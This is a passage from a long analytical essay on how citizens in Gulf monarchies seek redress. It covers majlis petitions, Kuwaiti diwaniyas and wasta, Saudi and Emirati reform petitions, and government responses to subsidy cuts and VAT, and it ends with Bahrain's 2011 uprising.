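Saudi Arabia has written this custom into law. Article 43 of its Basic Law (in English in the Constitute Project's *Saudi Arabia 1992 (rev. 2013)*) opens the majlises of the king and crown prince to all citizens and to anyone with a grievance. It also lets everyone write to the authorities on any topic. But the article does not require a reply, so officials who leave a petition unanswered do not violate it.

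Waheed Hashim, a Saudi political scientist, defended the system in March 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world. He argued in Arab News' *Saudi stability attributed to leadership’s open-door policy* (2011) that any citizen, "high or low", could take a problem to the king without an intermediary. In his view, this let rulers understand and solve people's real problems, which explained the kingdom's stability. He has a point about access and speed. If a man's file has sat in a ministry for a year, a note from the governor may get it moving in a day, and he doesn't need a lawyer to get one.

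His claim about information is weaker. King Fahd held weekly audiences, yet the 1991 petition shocked the ruling family, so people had evidently not told him everything. People who come to ask a ruler for help, such as a hospital bed, have good reason not to say that they also want an elected parliament.

A ruler can also hear only a limited number of people. Suppose the Saudi king and the governors of the 13 provinces each received 200 petitioners a week for 50 weeks. They would hear 140,000 people a year, or about one Saudi in 140. If one Saudi in 20 had a serious grievance each year, six out of seven would not get a hearing. Someone has to decide who gets in, and people with connections are likely to do better.

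No published study seems to track what happens to petitions made at a Gulf ruler's or governor's majlis. Defenders of the majlis can point to people who got what they asked for, but nobody outside the ruler's office knows how many did not.

### Diwaniyas, shame and connections

The evidence on personal requests is better for Kuwait. For *The Diwaniyya*, a doctoral thesis in anthropology, Redman (2014) spent 18 months there between 2006 and 2010, visiting diwaniyas in the evenings and formally interviewing 58 people. He concluded that Kuwaiti men went to diwaniyas so often because hosting and visiting kept up their wasta, a word for both the personal connections that can get something done and the go-between who uses them. Citizens need wasta, he argued, because the state gives them a great deal, but through a slow and opaque bureaucracy.

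Diwaniyas were once a luxury of merchant families, but oil money let ordinary Kuwaitis afford them. A survey published in 1984 found that 77.8 per cent of Kuwaitis attended them. A 2005 directory listed 3,522 diwaniyas and left out many more.

In one of Redman's cases, a member of parliament had failed to approve a construction firm's project. Two young engineers from the firm found out which night he received guests. On their first visit they introduced themselves and described the project, and a week later they went back and talked for longer. The approval came before a third visit, and they returned once to thank him. The visits may have worked, though he might have approved the project anyway.

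Some of the other cases show how shame can make it hard for a host to refuse a request. A stranger walked into a wealthy family's diwaniya and asked for 600 dinars (about 2,150 dollars) to settle a bank debt. The host's brother took him into a side room and gave him the full amount. At another diwaniya, a tenant begged his landlord in front of the guests to forgive two months' rent, and the landlord agreed. A member of the first family told Redman that people in need come on the formal evenings, when the host doesn't want to look bad in front of his guests.

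This is the best argument that custom can bind a powerful man without law. But both hosts were giving up their own money, and the tenant's landlord had to answer in front of an audience. Visitors to a ruler's majlis see the petition handed over but usually don't see the decision, so the ruler can be gracious in public and let a ministry refuse later.

The elected deputy had a different reason to help, which was that he needed votes. Deputies who specialised in such favours were common enough that Kuwaitis called them "service" deputies. Diwaniyas have continued since the Assembly closed, and Arab Times' *Gatherings are schools* (2026) covers one that Bahrain's ambassador hosted in November 2026. But no one at them now has a parliamentary seat to defend, so a person asked for a favour risks less by refusing than before.

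Favours for people with the right acquaintances also harm the public or people who follow the rules. A student who had failed his final accounting exam for the fourth and last time asked a friend for help, because the friend's uncle taught the course. The three men talked quietly at a diwaniya for less than half an hour, and according to the friend the student passed. A doctor who handled applications for state-funded treatment abroad told his family that deputies pressed him to send supporters who were not ill, and he eventually quit.

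Redman found his interviewees through acquaintances, so his study can't show how often requests succeed. Of the 58 interviewees, 49 were Kuwaiti men and only six were Kuwaiti women, which partly reflects who attends diwaniyas. Diwaniyas include women marginally during elections and have otherwise not adapted to their presence (Al-Nakib and Al-Khonaini 2021). Connections also had limits for the men who attended. By November 2010 the Kuwaiti authorities had demolished about 13,000 diwaniyas built illegally on public land, and many owners had assumed that nobody would enforce the law.

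### What surveys can tell us

Pollsters telephoned 649 Qataris in the winter of 2014 to 2015, with a response rate of 34 per cent. About 80 per cent took part in a majlis of some kind, mostly ordinary social gatherings rather than rulers' audiences. A quarter of participants had contacted a person or institution to voice a concern. People who attended a majlis felt they had more influence over the state than those who did not. But the survey measured only how much influence people felt they had, and people with influence may be more likely to attend.

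An earlier Qatari survey, in December 2010, suggests what people may want from such connections. Gengler, Tessler and colleagues (2011) interviewed a representative sample face to face about formal civic associations, which are not the same as majlises. Participation was 64 per cent higher among men with above-average interest in politics, but 32 per cent lower among men who valued democracy more than average. The researchers concluded that Qataris joined associations largely to get a bigger share of state benefits. That conclusion goes beyond what the survey measured, but it fits what Redman found in Kuwait.

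*Wasta and Democratic Attitudes in the Middle East* (2023), which uses Arab Barometer surveys from across the region, finds that widespread wasta makes people less satisfied with their governments and more interested in democracy. But people who use wasta want to protect their advantages. If this also holds in the Gulf, these people have the least reason to demand fair rules, even though they are best placed to do so.

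None of these surveys measured the share of requests that succeeded, or compared the success of people with and without connections.

### Petitions for political reform

Gulf governments have treated collective petitions very differently from personal requests. A ruler can grant a man a loan without giving up any power, but collective petitions have often asked him to share it. Even Kuwait's constitution, which lets any individual write to the authorities, allows only legally constituted organisations to write on behalf of a group.

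In January 2003, 104 Saudis sent Crown Prince Abdullah, who was running the country, a petition for an elected legislature, independent courts and freedom of expression (Human Rights Watch (2003)). He met some of the signatories and in June convened a "national dialogue" that included Shia scholars (Human Rights Watch (2003)). In October the government announced municipal elections. The petition may have contributed to that decision, but al-Qaeda bombings in Riyadh and American pressure had also given the rulers reasons to appear open to reform.

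The signatories' access depended on their being discreet. Khalid al-Dakhil, a professor and signatory, told The Washington Times (2004) that the reformers had a tacit understanding with Abdullah that they would not make the public debate too noisy. Abdullah agreed that change was needed but said he could not achieve it alone. In February 2004, about 800 people signed another petition, which asked for a timetable (Business Recorder).

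The following month the authorities arrested 13 reformers. They freed the ten who signed a promise to stop petitioning in public and held the three who refused, according to Human Rights Watch (2005). About 8,000 people, most of them Kuwaitis, petitioned King Fahd to release the three (Dawn, *Fahd urged to release three reformists*, 2004). In May 2005 a court sentenced them to six, seven and nine years. Abdullah pardoned them that August, days after he became king. No rule had required him to receive the reformers in 2003 or to free them in 2005.

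Saudi reformers petitioned for political change again in early 2011, even though the king had just announced benefits worth 30 to 36 billion dollars, according to The World (2016). Many of their demands were old. Petitioners had been asking for an elected Shura Council with full powers since the Gulf war of 1991, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2008), but the king still appoints every member.

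The 133 Emiratis who petitioned their president in March 2011 did so politely, asking God to help him and signing themselves "Your Sincere Sons", according to AOHR UK's *Documented Trial of 94 UAE Nationals* (2021). After the first arrests that April, the authorities moved against Al Islah, an Islamist association that had operated legally since 1974 and to which some signatories belonged. In 2013 they tried 94 people on charges of running a secret organisation to overthrow the government. The court gave 56 of them ten years in prison, five of them seven years, and eight who were abroad fifteen years, and acquitted 25 (Gulf News' *UAE security trial*).

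The trial was about more than signing the petition. The charges concerned Al Islah, and Gulf rulers had feared Islamist movements long before the petition. But the first five people arrested in 2011 included liberals, which suggests that the authorities also objected to the demand for elections. In 2024 and 2025 the authorities prosecuted another group of critics, most of whom they had already convicted in 2013, according to MENA Rights Group's *The “UAE84” case* (2026).

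### The Monday diwaniyas

Kuwait's 1989–90 campaign to restore parliament came closest to forcing a ruler to answer. Former deputies organised it and met on Mondays in diwaniyas because the constitution bars the security forces from private meetings. Organisers told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that crowds reached 8,000.

The government threatened legal action against anyone who held political meetings, including in diwaniyas. On 8 January 1990 security forces broke up a gathering of 2,000 people in Jahra, west of the capital, and beat a 70-year-old former deputy. Two weeks later they dispersed another and arrested ten people, whom they released without charge (Human Rights Watch). Officials also negotiated with the campaigners for three months, and in April announced the interim National Council. MEES's *The Political Scene* (1990) reported that the council did not satisfy the 32 former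 deputies who wanted the whole constitution restored. In *A Military Solution Will Destroy Kuwait* (1991), the opposition leader Ahmad al-Khatib told Halliday that the ruling family "did not respond" to the campaign's demands.

But the family is unlikely to have offered even a weak council without pressure. Because of the campaign, the opposition also had leaders and an agreed demand by the time the Iraqi invasion made it harder for the family to refuse.

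| Campaign | Main demand | Response to campaigners | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, 1989–90 | Return of parliament | Talks, police dispersals and arrests | Granted in 1992, after the Iraqi invasion |
| Saudi Arabia, 2003–04 | Elected legislature | Audience with the crown prince, then arrests | Not granted |
| Saudi Arabia, 2011 | Elected legislature | Ban on demonstrations; more state benefits | Not granted |
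| UAE, 2011 | Elected council with full powers | Arrests; later a mass trial that included some signatories | More voters, but no full powers |
| Saudi Arabia, 2016 | End of male guardianship over women | Arrest of leading campaigners in 2018 | Partly granted by decree in 2019 |

More than 14,000 Saudi women signed the 2016 petition, according to The Washington Times (2016). Three years later the government let adult women travel without a male guardian's permission. By then it had arrested Aziza al-Yousef, one of the petition's best-known supporters. The government seems to have wanted the reform, which helped its plans to bring more women into work, without appearing to give in to campaigners.

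### Complaints online

In 2014 the Saudi royal court opened a website called Tawasol ("communication"), where citizens could complain to the king about government services (The Express Tribune's *Saudis get Internet hotline to the king* (2014)). Saudi citizens and foreign residents can also propose changes to the law through the Shura Council's website, according to Riyadh Municipality's *Electronic Petition Service*. A council committee reviews petitions, and the council's speaker described it as "a bridge between the council and citizens" in Oxford Business Group's *Abdullah Al Sheikh*.

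A complaints website can help people who have no connections. A woman who would be out of place at a governor's majlis can send a complaint from home and keep a record of when she sent it. If the government sets a deadline, officials must respond by then, at least on paper. But officials who miss it answer to their superiors, not to her, and they can meet it by rejecting the complaint. They can also refuse a complaint online without the shame of doing so in front of guests at a majlis.

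### Counting successes

To judge these channels, an outsider would need a register of all requests, including refused ones, with each request's date and type, the decision, the reason for it and the time it took. Names could stay private. For collective petitions, the register would also have to show what happened to the signatories over the next few years.

Even a high success rate could overstate the effect of a majlis. Suppose a governor grants 600 of 1,000 requests, and the ministries would have approved 500 of those anyway. His majlis has then changed the result of only 100 requests. Researchers could estimate this effect by comparing his petitioners with people who made similar requests through the ordinary office.

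Researchers could measure wasta by sending offices enquiries that differ only in whether the sender's family name is prominent or obscure. If the prominent names got more help, connections would be the likely reason. Testing whether citizens can make a ruler answer would be harder, because the register would also have to record which requests he had wanted to refuse.

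## Do Gulf governments change course when citizens object to cuts and taxes?

Gulf governments have sometimes reversed cuts or handed out large sums after citizens complained, but they have also kept unpopular taxes for years. Saudi Arabia restored state employees' allowances seven months after cutting them in 2016, yet it has kept VAT at 15 per cent since 2020. Budgets are useful evidence of citizens' influence because a government that raises the pay of most working Saudis spends billions, whereas a governor who listens politely to a petitioner gives up little.

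In the table, the delay runs from the measure to the response or, for protests about jobs, from the start of the protests to the response.

| Measure or grievance | Public reaction | Government response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, early 2011: unemployment and housing costs | Petitions; small protests, mostly in the Eastern Province | Two spending packages worth about 130 billion dollars | The first came before any large protest |
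| Oman, early 2011: unemployment and corruption | Large protests, especially in Sohar | New ministers, jobs, unemployment benefit, more powers for the Shura Council | Days for the jobs, months for the powers |
| Saudi Arabia, September 2016: cuts to state employees' pay | Discontent; calls for protests in April 2017 | Allowances restored | Seven months |
| Saudi Arabia, January 2018: 5% VAT and dearer petrol | Complaints online | Monthly allowance for state employees | Less than a week |
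| Saudi Arabia, May 2020: VAT tripled to 15% | No large protests | No reversal | None in six years |
| Oman, May 2021: unemployment and layoffs | Protests in more than ten cities | Promise of up to 32,000 jobs | Two days |
| Saudi Arabia, October 2026: dearer electricity and water from 2027 | A Saudi newspaper reported approval | Monthly payments and a higher minimum wage | Same day |

### The spending of 2011

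King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced his first spending package in February 2011, after uprisings brought down the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt. He announced a larger one in March, a week after police turned out in force in Riyadh to prevent a planned day of protest. Together, the packages were worth about $130 billion, though much of the money was for projects that would take years. The packages included homes, unemployment benefit, a minimum wage for state employees and 60,000 jobs at the interior ministry, which runs the police.

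The government had not planned this spending when it published its 2011 budget in December 2010, before the uprisings spread. Oil at more than 100 dollars a barrel made the packages affordable, but their timing suggests that the king was worried. He did not give the petitioners the elected council they had asked for.

Omanis protested in larger numbers and won a little more. Reuters journalists Barrington and Barbuscia report that the demonstrations subsided after Sultan Qaboos sacked the government, created thousands of jobs and gave money to the unemployed. He also gave the elected chamber the powers that his successor cut back in 2021.

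### Saudi Arabia's pay cuts and its VAT

In September 2016, after a long slump in the oil price, the Saudi government cut ministers' salaries by 20 per cent. It also stopped annual raises and at least 21 allowances and bonuses for other state employees, according to Argaam's *These are the Saudi pay cuts that were reversed by royal decree* (2017). Government employees, about two-thirds of working Saudis, had never had their pay cut before. On 22 April 2017 King Salman reversed all these cuts and gave the forces fighting in Yemen two months' extra salary.

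Saudi officials gave economic reasons for restoring state employees' perks. The first-quarter deficit was about half what the budget had projected, and a minister of state, Mohammed Alsheikh, said the money would stimulate growth (Pinsent Masons). But the state news agency said the aim was to "comfort" citizens (Public Finance Focus, *Saudi Arabia restores civil service perks*, 2017). People had called for protests in four cities that weekend (The Express Tribune, *Saudi Arabia restores perks to state employees, boosting markets*, 2017). The king probably took longer than a weekend to decide on such an expensive package, so the calls for protest may have mattered less than the months of discontent before them.

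The government then began to pair price rises with payments. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (Gengler, Shockley and Ewers, 2019) describes the Citizen's Account, launched in 2017, as a merger of several cash benefits that redirected money to poorer citizens. The first payments went out that December, shortly before energy prices rose and VAT began. Many state employees earned too much to benefit fully, and within a week of the increases the king gave them a cost-of-living allowance of 1,000 riyals (267 dollars) a month.

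In May 2020 the government ended that allowance and announced it would triple VAT. The pandemic and a price war with Russia had cut its oil income, and the finance minister had warned a week earlier of "painful" measures (Responsible Statecraft (2020)). Mohammed bin Salman said in 2021 that the higher rate would last five years at most. In 2022 oil passed 100 dollars a barrel and the budget went into surplus, but the rate stayed at 15 per cent.

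### Oman's protests of May 2021

On 23 May 2021 unemployed Omanis gathered outside the labour ministry's office in Sohar, where the largest protests of 2011 had begun. Demonstrations spread across the country within days. In Salalah, protesters chanted "Where is the oil and gas?", according to Al-Monitor's *Omanis demand benefits from economic reforms* (2021). The chant is evidence against Beblawi's idea that people who pay no tax do not feel cheated when a government misuses money, because these protesters seem to have regarded the oil as theirs whether or not they paid tax.

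Oman's government sent officials to hear the protesters' demands, and on the third day Sultan Haitham ordered the creation of up to 32,000 full-time or part-time jobs (Carnegie Endowment). The state would also pay private firms 500 dollars a month for each Omani they hired that year. The armed forces opened recruitment two days later (The New Arab, *Oman military steps up recruitment after jobs protests*).

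The New Arab's *What's behind Oman's recent protests?* reports that most of the 32,000 jobs the government promised were already in its plan for 2021. The protests may have led the government to announce the jobs sooner and to add the wage subsidy.

Police also used tear gas and arrested demonstrators. They released one protest leader, Abdulaziz al-Balushi, a day after his arrest, after supporters campaigned for him on Twitter. Another activist, Ibrahim al-Balushi, had to sign a pledge not to protest or promote protests online, according to the Middle East Democracy Center's *Oman's new sultan sees first labor protests*. Many young Omanis also wanted structural economic reform and a stronger Shura Council (Arab Gulf States Institute), but the sultan did not return the powers he had taken from the council that January. He kept the 5 per cent VAT, which had begun five weeks before the protests.

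### Fear, money or an existing plan?

A government that gives way may fear unrest. It may also have more money than it expected, or have already decided to change course. The cases help to separate these explanations, but there are too few to be conclusive.

An existing plan explains much of Oman's promise in 2021 but not the Saudi packages of 2011. Better finances clearly made it easier to restore Saudi allowances in 2017, but oil was only about 5 dollars a barrel more expensive than when the government had cut them. VAT did not come down in 2022, when oil income recovered much more, which suggests that a recovery is not enough to reverse an unpopular measure. King Fahd had also made expensive concessions after the 1991 petition, when his government was short of money.

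This leaves a good case that the government acted out of fear, or at least concern about discontent. The pay cuts hit soldiers and police as well as clerks, and a ruler depends on their obedience. VAT spreads a smaller loss across everyone who shops, including foreigners, so it gives no single group as strong a reason to organise. But the Saudi government may have kept VAT because it brings in steady revenue that does not depend on oil, and might have kept it even if more people had protested. A stronger test would compare two equally valuable measures, only one of which had provoked protests.

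The record also leaves out cuts that rulers never tried because they expected anger. According to Gengler and colleagues, Bahrain repeatedly put off reducing food subsidies while it worked out how to compensate poorer citizens. Kuwait had to scale back several subsidy cuts substantially, as *Sustainable Policy for Water Pricing in Kuwait* (2020) notes. Oman announced in 2020 that it would tax high incomes by 2022, but the tax will now start in 2028. Expected objections from citizens may have influenced all these decisions, but higher oil prices after 2020 also made Oman's tax less urgent. Cabinet records could show which reason mattered more, as British diplomatic records did for Oman in the 1970s.

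### Which cuts do citizens accept?

The best survey evidence comes from Qatar. Gengler and colleagues used two telephone surveys of representative samples of Qatari citizens, 812 people in early 2016 and 788 in early 2017. When asked directly, people tended to call nearly all their benefits essential, so the researchers included an experiment in the 2016 survey that forced people to choose.

Each person heard about two "baskets", each containing two randomly picked benefits, and said which they would rather keep if the state had to save money. They did this three times. Because the benefits were random, the researchers could estimate how much including each one changed the likelihood that people would choose a basket.

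| Benefit in the basket | Effect on the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Free education | +13 |
| Free health care | +9 |
| Free water and electricity | +8 |
| Government job opportunities | +4 |
| Land allotment | 0 |
| Social allowance | −6 |
| No taxes | −9 |
| Marriage allowance | −18 |

Qataris preferred services that every citizen receives, such as free electricity, to benefits that depend on eligibility or connections, such as plots of land, even though the land can be worth far more. They also cared less about avoiding taxes than rentier theory suggests. In a similar experiment on government spending, including education or health each made a spending package about 18 percentage points more likely to be chosen, while including involvement in regional crises made it 24 points less likely.

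These results show what people would give up first but not whether they would accept losing it, so the 2017 survey let them reject every option. Asked how the state should close a deficit, 30.4 per cent chose a tax on goods and services, 23.4 per cent lower allowances, 12.2 per cent paying for water and electricity, and 6.8 per cent lower public salaries. Another 27.2 per cent rejected all four, although the interviewers had not offered that answer.

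Older Qataris were more likely to reject every measure. Among those aged 27 to 50, people from households with below-average incomes were also more likely to do so. Support for the tax rose from 23 per cent in the poorest quarter of households to 37 per cent in the richest. The researchers suggest that richer Qataris expect to get more back from the state through their connections. A simpler explanation is that a tax on goods takes a larger share of a poor family's income. The survey data are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

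The Saudi government's decisions to reverse the pay cuts and keep the VAT fit this ranking. But Saudis are poorer than Qataris on average, and the Qataris were judging a tax they have never paid. The ranking may not hold elsewhere in the Gulf either.

### Do taxes make citizens demand a say?

People who accept a tax may still want something in return. When Oman announced its income tax, the Quincy Institute's *Will Oman’s new income tax be the start* (2020) asked whether the tax would lead Omanis to demand representation more openly. The tax has not begun, so the answer is not yet known.

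No published survey experiment in the Gulf seems to test directly whether taxes make citizens want elected representatives to have more control over the budget. Researchers could tell a random half of their respondents about a coming tax, then ask everyone how much control an elected council should have over the budget. If those told about the tax wanted the council to have more control than the others did, the tax would be the likely cause.

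The study closest to this question is *Citizen-State Relations in Qatar in the Age of Austerity* (2024), a thesis that combines survey data with qualitative research. It found that Qataris strongly opposed cuts and wanted transparency and accountability, but also expressed complete support for their government. The study did not vary whether people faced a tax, so it can't show that taxes caused these demands. Respondents may also have hesitated to criticise their rulers.

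Oman offers a rough comparison, because Omanis called for a stronger council both in 2011, when the country had no VAT, and in 2021, soon after VAT began. Taxes may strengthen such demands, but Omanis also made them when there was no VAT. The Middle East Institute article *Gulf's new social contract* suggested that frightened citizens might accept taxes in return for security, without gaining more political participation. Saudi Arabia's experience since 2020 is consistent with this, although its citizens risk prison if they campaign for representation.

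Foreigners have no political rights, but those who are highly paid can put some pressure on tax policy by leaving. *Public awareness and perceptions of taxation in a changing Gulf economy*, by Ewers, Ashi and Shockley, describes an earlier Qatari survey in which expatriates were moderately more likely to say they would leave if the country introduced a VAT of 5 or 10 per cent.

### Cuts and relief since the 2026 war

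The war has hurt most Gulf budgets, but governments have tried to shield citizens from the cost. Kuwait's 2026/27 budget keeps subsidies on basic goods, according to Arab Times' *Subsidies continue to ease Kuwaiti citizens' troubles* (2026). Đại Đoàn Kết's *Vùng Vịnh tăng trợ cấp chi phí sinh hoạt cho người dân* (2026) reports that several governments have increased subsidies and social support as food and energy prices rise.

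Qatar cut foreign aid by about 85 per cent and the budgets of state bodies by up to 30 per cent, according to *Qatar Implements Sweeping Spending Cuts Amid Regional Conflict* (Lion, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. The aid cut fits a 2016 poll in which spending on regional crises was Qataris' lowest priority. But foreign aid is easy for any government to cut, because the people who lose it live abroad. If the war leads to deeper cuts in 2027, as one economist in the report expects, the government may find it harder to spare citizens.

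On 25 October 2026 Saudi Arabia's state power and water companies announced higher tariffs from 1 January 2027, and King Salman ordered support for citizens the same day (Asharq Al-Awsat's *King Salman Directs Citizen Support Measures Ahead of 2027 Electricity, Water Tariffs* (2026)). Several groups will receive 500 riyals (133 dollars) a month (Emarat Al Youm's *خادم الحرمين يوجه ببدل شهري 500 ريال لعدد من الفئات* (2026)). The minimum wage for Saudis in private firms will also rise (Mostafa's *Saudi Arabia announces support measures as electricity and water tariffs rise* (2026)). In November the government added up to three months of wage support for eligible workers (Arab News' *Saudi Arabia to support wages of eligible workers* (2026)).

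*Saudi citizens welcome new financial support measures* (Alhamawi, 2026) reported a favourable reaction the day after the king's order. That is weak evidence, because Saudi newspapers rarely criticise royal orders and nobody had yet received a higher bill. The timing of the government's concessions is more informative. In 2017 the government took seven months to undo its pay cuts, and in 2018 it took days to compensate state employees for higher prices. In 2026 it announced compensation together with the price rise. It seems to have learned to expect discontent, which gives citizens some influence over how it makes cuts even when they don't protest.

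## Why did Bahrain's uprising of 2011 happen despite state benefits?

In 2011 Bahrain's citizens paid no income tax, studied free of charge up to university and could apply for subsidised housing. Two days before the uprising began, King Hamad promised every family 1,000 dinars (about 2,650 dollars). Ten days after that promise, perhaps a quarter of all citizens were protesting in the streets against his government. Bahrain had less oil money to share than its richest neighbours, and it distributed the benefits unequally. But the protesters' first demands were for an elected government, which the payment did not address.

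The most detailed account is the *Report of the Bahrain Independent Commission of Inquiry* (Bassiouni, Rodley and colleagues, 2011), by five foreign jurists whom the king appointed in July 2011. It reconstructs the events almost hour by hour. The commission drew heavily on police records, but it also found serious abuses by the government that had appointed it, which makes those findings hard to dismiss as partisan.

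### From the royal payment to the emergency

After protests brought down Tunisia's president in January, a Facebook page called for demonstrations in Bahrain on 14 February, the tenth anniversary of a referendum on political reform. A youth group behind the call wanted a new constitution, a fully elected parliament and an elected prime minister. The group would have kept the Al Khalifa family on the throne but barred its members from other top posts. The king announced his payment on 12 February, officially to mark the same anniversary.

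About 6,000 people joined some 55 protests on 14 February. That evening police fatally shot Ali Almeshaima in the back, and the next morning they killed another man, Fadel Matrouk, at Almeshaima's funeral. Mourners and other protesters then occupied the Pearl Roundabout, a large junction in the capital, Manama. The king let them stay, but before dawn on 17 February more than 1,000 police cleared the camp. They fatally shot three people there and a fourth nearby. When marchers tried to return the next day, soldiers and police opened fire, and one man suffered a fatal head wound.

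On 19 February the crown prince, Salman, arranged for the troops to withdraw and let the protesters return. The king had authorised him to open talks with all parties. The crowds then grew enormously.

| Date | Gathering | Estimated size | Equivalent share of citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Protests across the country | 6,000 | 1% |
| 19 February | Return to the roundabout | 15,000 | 3% |
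| 21 February | Rally in support of the monarchy | 100,000 to 120,000 | 18% to 21% |
| 22 February | March for the dead, ending at the roundabout | 100,000 to 150,000 | 18% to 26% |

The shares are based on the 2010 census count of 568,399 citizens, and are somewhat too high if foreigners attended. The interior ministry put the rally for the monarchy at 400,000, which would have been 70 per cent of all citizens, including children. The other estimates are rough too. But even if the true figures for 21 and 22 February were half the estimates, about a fifth of citizens turned out over the two days, assuming that few people went to both.

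The organisers of the loyalist rally defended the monarchy, but they also complained of corruption and discrimination and asked the king to revise the constitution.

The king pardoned 308 people and replaced four ministers, but formal talks never began. By 13 March the crown prince had agreed to discuss a parliament "with full authority", fairer voting districts and a government that reflected the people's will. His draft agreement would have put the results to a referendum. Al Wefaq, the largest of the political societies that Bahrain has in place of parties, insisted instead that an elected assembly write a new constitution.

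The commission thought that accepting the crown prince's offer could have led to significant reform. It suggested that Al Wefaq expected to gain more from the protests and distrusted the government after earlier broken promises. Al Wefaq may have misjudged its strength, but it had reason to doubt that the crown prince could deliver what he offered. The business figures his team consulted rejected the idea of an elected prime minister, and the king's uncle had been prime minister since independence in 1971.

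Meanwhile, order broke down. Three opposition groups called for a republic, Sunnis and Shia fought in several places, and gangs attacked South Asian workers, beating one Pakistani man to death. On 13 March protesters blocked the main highway through Manama's financial district. Saudi troops crossed the causeway into Bahrain the following evening, and units from other Gulf states came later. The king declared a three-month emergency on 15 March, and the next day security forces cleared the roundabout again.

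### What the commission found

The inquiry covered 35 deaths, according to PBS's *Independent Commission*. The dead included protesters, foreign workers, police officers and five people who died under torture. The commission found no sign that anyone had ordered the police to kill demonstrators, but it concluded that the police had used unnecessary and disproportionate force, partly because of poor training and weak command.

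The commission found that detainees suffered physical and psychological abuse that in "many cases" amounted to torture, according to Human Rights Watch. Interrogators used it as a punishment, according to JURIST's *Bahrain government committed human rights violations* (2011). The commission also documented dawn arrests, unfair trials and, according to PBS, forced confessions. In one case, a special court under a military judge sentenced 20 medical workers to 5 to 15 years in prison, though they were free pending appeal when the commission reported in November.

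The king accepted an inquiry that criticised his own security forces, which few Gulf rulers have done. But the inquiry had no power to punish anyone. Amnesty International's *Bahrain*, a follow-up on the inquiry's recommendations, found that scores of activists were still in prison and that investigations into torture and killings had not been thorough enough.

### What the strikes achieved

Bahrain is the best Gulf case for studying what happens when citizens withhold work. On 19 February the trade union federation threatened a general strike unless the army left the streets. The army left that day and the federation suspended the strike, but many people stopped work on the 20th anyway. Teachers refused to work at 45 schools, lawyers walked out, and employees demonstrated at Alba, the national aluminium company.

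The commission cites estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of employees went on strike. Citizens made up only 17 per cent of workers by the commission's count, and a minority in GLMM's later figure, so the estimates cannot be right for the whole workforce unless huge numbers of foreigners joined. The estimates may cover only Bahraini employees, in which case most of the workforce kept working.

The threat of a strike may have hastened the army's withdrawal, but it was at most one reason among several, because the crown prince was already trying to start talks and the shootings had caused an outcry. The teachers stayed out until 24 February, and their society said they had "paralysed" the education ministry. The ministry hired temporary replacements, and the society objected to plans to give some of them permanent contracts. The king replaced four ministers, but not the education minister.

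Strikers also had little power to reduce the government's income. Roughly four-fifths of Bahrain's oil came from an offshore field that it shares with Saudi Arabia and that the Saudi state oil company operates. Bahraini teachers could close schools and metalworkers could perhaps slow aluminium exports, but neither could interrupt the income from that field.

The government and the companies it controlled had much more power over the strikers. The federation called another general strike on 13 March, and in the crackdown that followed, employers dismissed thousands of people. The commission examined sackings in the ministries, at Alba, at the airline Gulf Air and at the telecoms company Batelco. Bahrain's sovereign wealth fund, Mumtalakat, had holdings in Alba and Gulf Air, so the state employed people well beyond the civil service. PBS reports that the commission found a purge of Shia from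 workplaces. Employers had rehired hundreds of people by the time the commission reported.

Mass dismissals can provoke a revolt, as in 1965, when the local oil company's decision to end several hundred workers' contracts set off weeks of unrest in which six protesters died. In 2011, however, the sackings were a punishment for revolt, and they came after soldiers had occupied the centre of Manama and police had begun to break up every demonstration, so families that had just lost a salary had little chance to protest. The strikes disrupted public services and may have helped bring about the army's brief withdrawal, but they did not win an elected government, and many of the people who took part lost their livelihoods.

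### Thin oil, discrimination or a broken promise?

One explanation is that Bahrain could not afford enough benefits, such as housing, to secure its citizens' political loyalty. The commission's oil figures are labelled as barrels a day but appear to be thousands of barrels a year. If so, Bahrain received about 117 barrels per citizen in 2010, while Kuwait produced more than 600. In August 2010, a newspaper reported that 53,000 Bahraini families were waiting for a government home. If each family had five members, that was almost half of all citizens.

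People also suspected that public wealth was going to others. A parliamentary investigation found in March 2010 that 65 square kilometres of public land, worth more than $40 billion, had passed to private ventures since 2003 without proper payment to the treasury. That is about $70,000 per citizen, so a gift of $2,650 per family may have seemed small by comparison.

But low oil income doesn't explain the uprising by itself. Bahrain's economy grew by 4 per cent in 2010, and official unemployment was below 4 per cent. Kuwait, with at least five times as much oil per citizen, also had mass demonstrations in 2011 and 2012. A shortage of money also doesn't explain why most of the people who kept protesting in Bahrain were Shia.

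Discrimination better explains the uprising. Unofficial estimates put Shia at 60 to 70 per cent of Bahrain's Muslims, but the ruling family is Sunni. A Bahraini human rights group reported in 2003 that Shia held 101 of 572 senior public posts, or 18 per cent, and few Shia served in the army or police. The government denied discriminating in housing, and some Sunnis pointed out that Shia dominated certain ministries, including health. Even so, most Shia were shut out of jobs in the security forces, which were a large benefit.

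The protesters' complaints were decades old by 2011. The first protests drew support from both Sunnis and Shia, and the organisers rejected any sectarian basis for their demands. Sunnis and Shia had campaigned together for an elected council in 1938 and again in the 1950s. The Middle East Institute's *Sectarian Divide and Rule in Bahrain* argues that the rulers saw such alliances as the greatest internal threat to their survival. It describes how they drew electoral districts and tried to use grants of citizenship to keep the opposition weak.

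The third explanation concerns the constitution. Hamad became ruler in 1999 after years of unrest over a parliament that his father had dissolved in 1975. He freed prisoners, invited exiles home and put a National Action Charter to a referendum in February 2001. About 89 per cent of eligible citizens voted, and 98.4 per cent of them approved it. Many expected an elected chamber to make the laws, with an appointed one to advise it.

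In February 2002 the king issued a constitution without a referendum. It created two chambers of 40 members each, one elected and one that he appoints, and no bill can become law unless the appointed chamber approves it. Members of the elected chamber can remove a minister only by a two-thirds vote, the threshold that Kuwait's drafters had rejected 40 years earlier, and they cannot remove the prime minister. Al Wefaq boycotted the 2002 election, took part in 2006 and 2010, and held 18 of the 40 elected seats when the uprising began.

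This history explains the date of the protests, the demand for a new constitution and the distrust that helped make the crown prince's talks fail. It does not explain why disappointment turned into a mass movement in 2011 rather than in 2002. The examples of Tunisia and Egypt explain much of the timing, and the killings explain much of the movement's size. The crowds on 22 February were many times larger than those on the first morning, before anyone had died.

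The three explanations overlap little. Scarce oil money limited what the government could offer, and this is the only one of the three problems that a cash payment could have eased. Discrimination left a majority with a shared grievance, and the broken promise gave protesters of both sects a common programme.

### Gengler's survey

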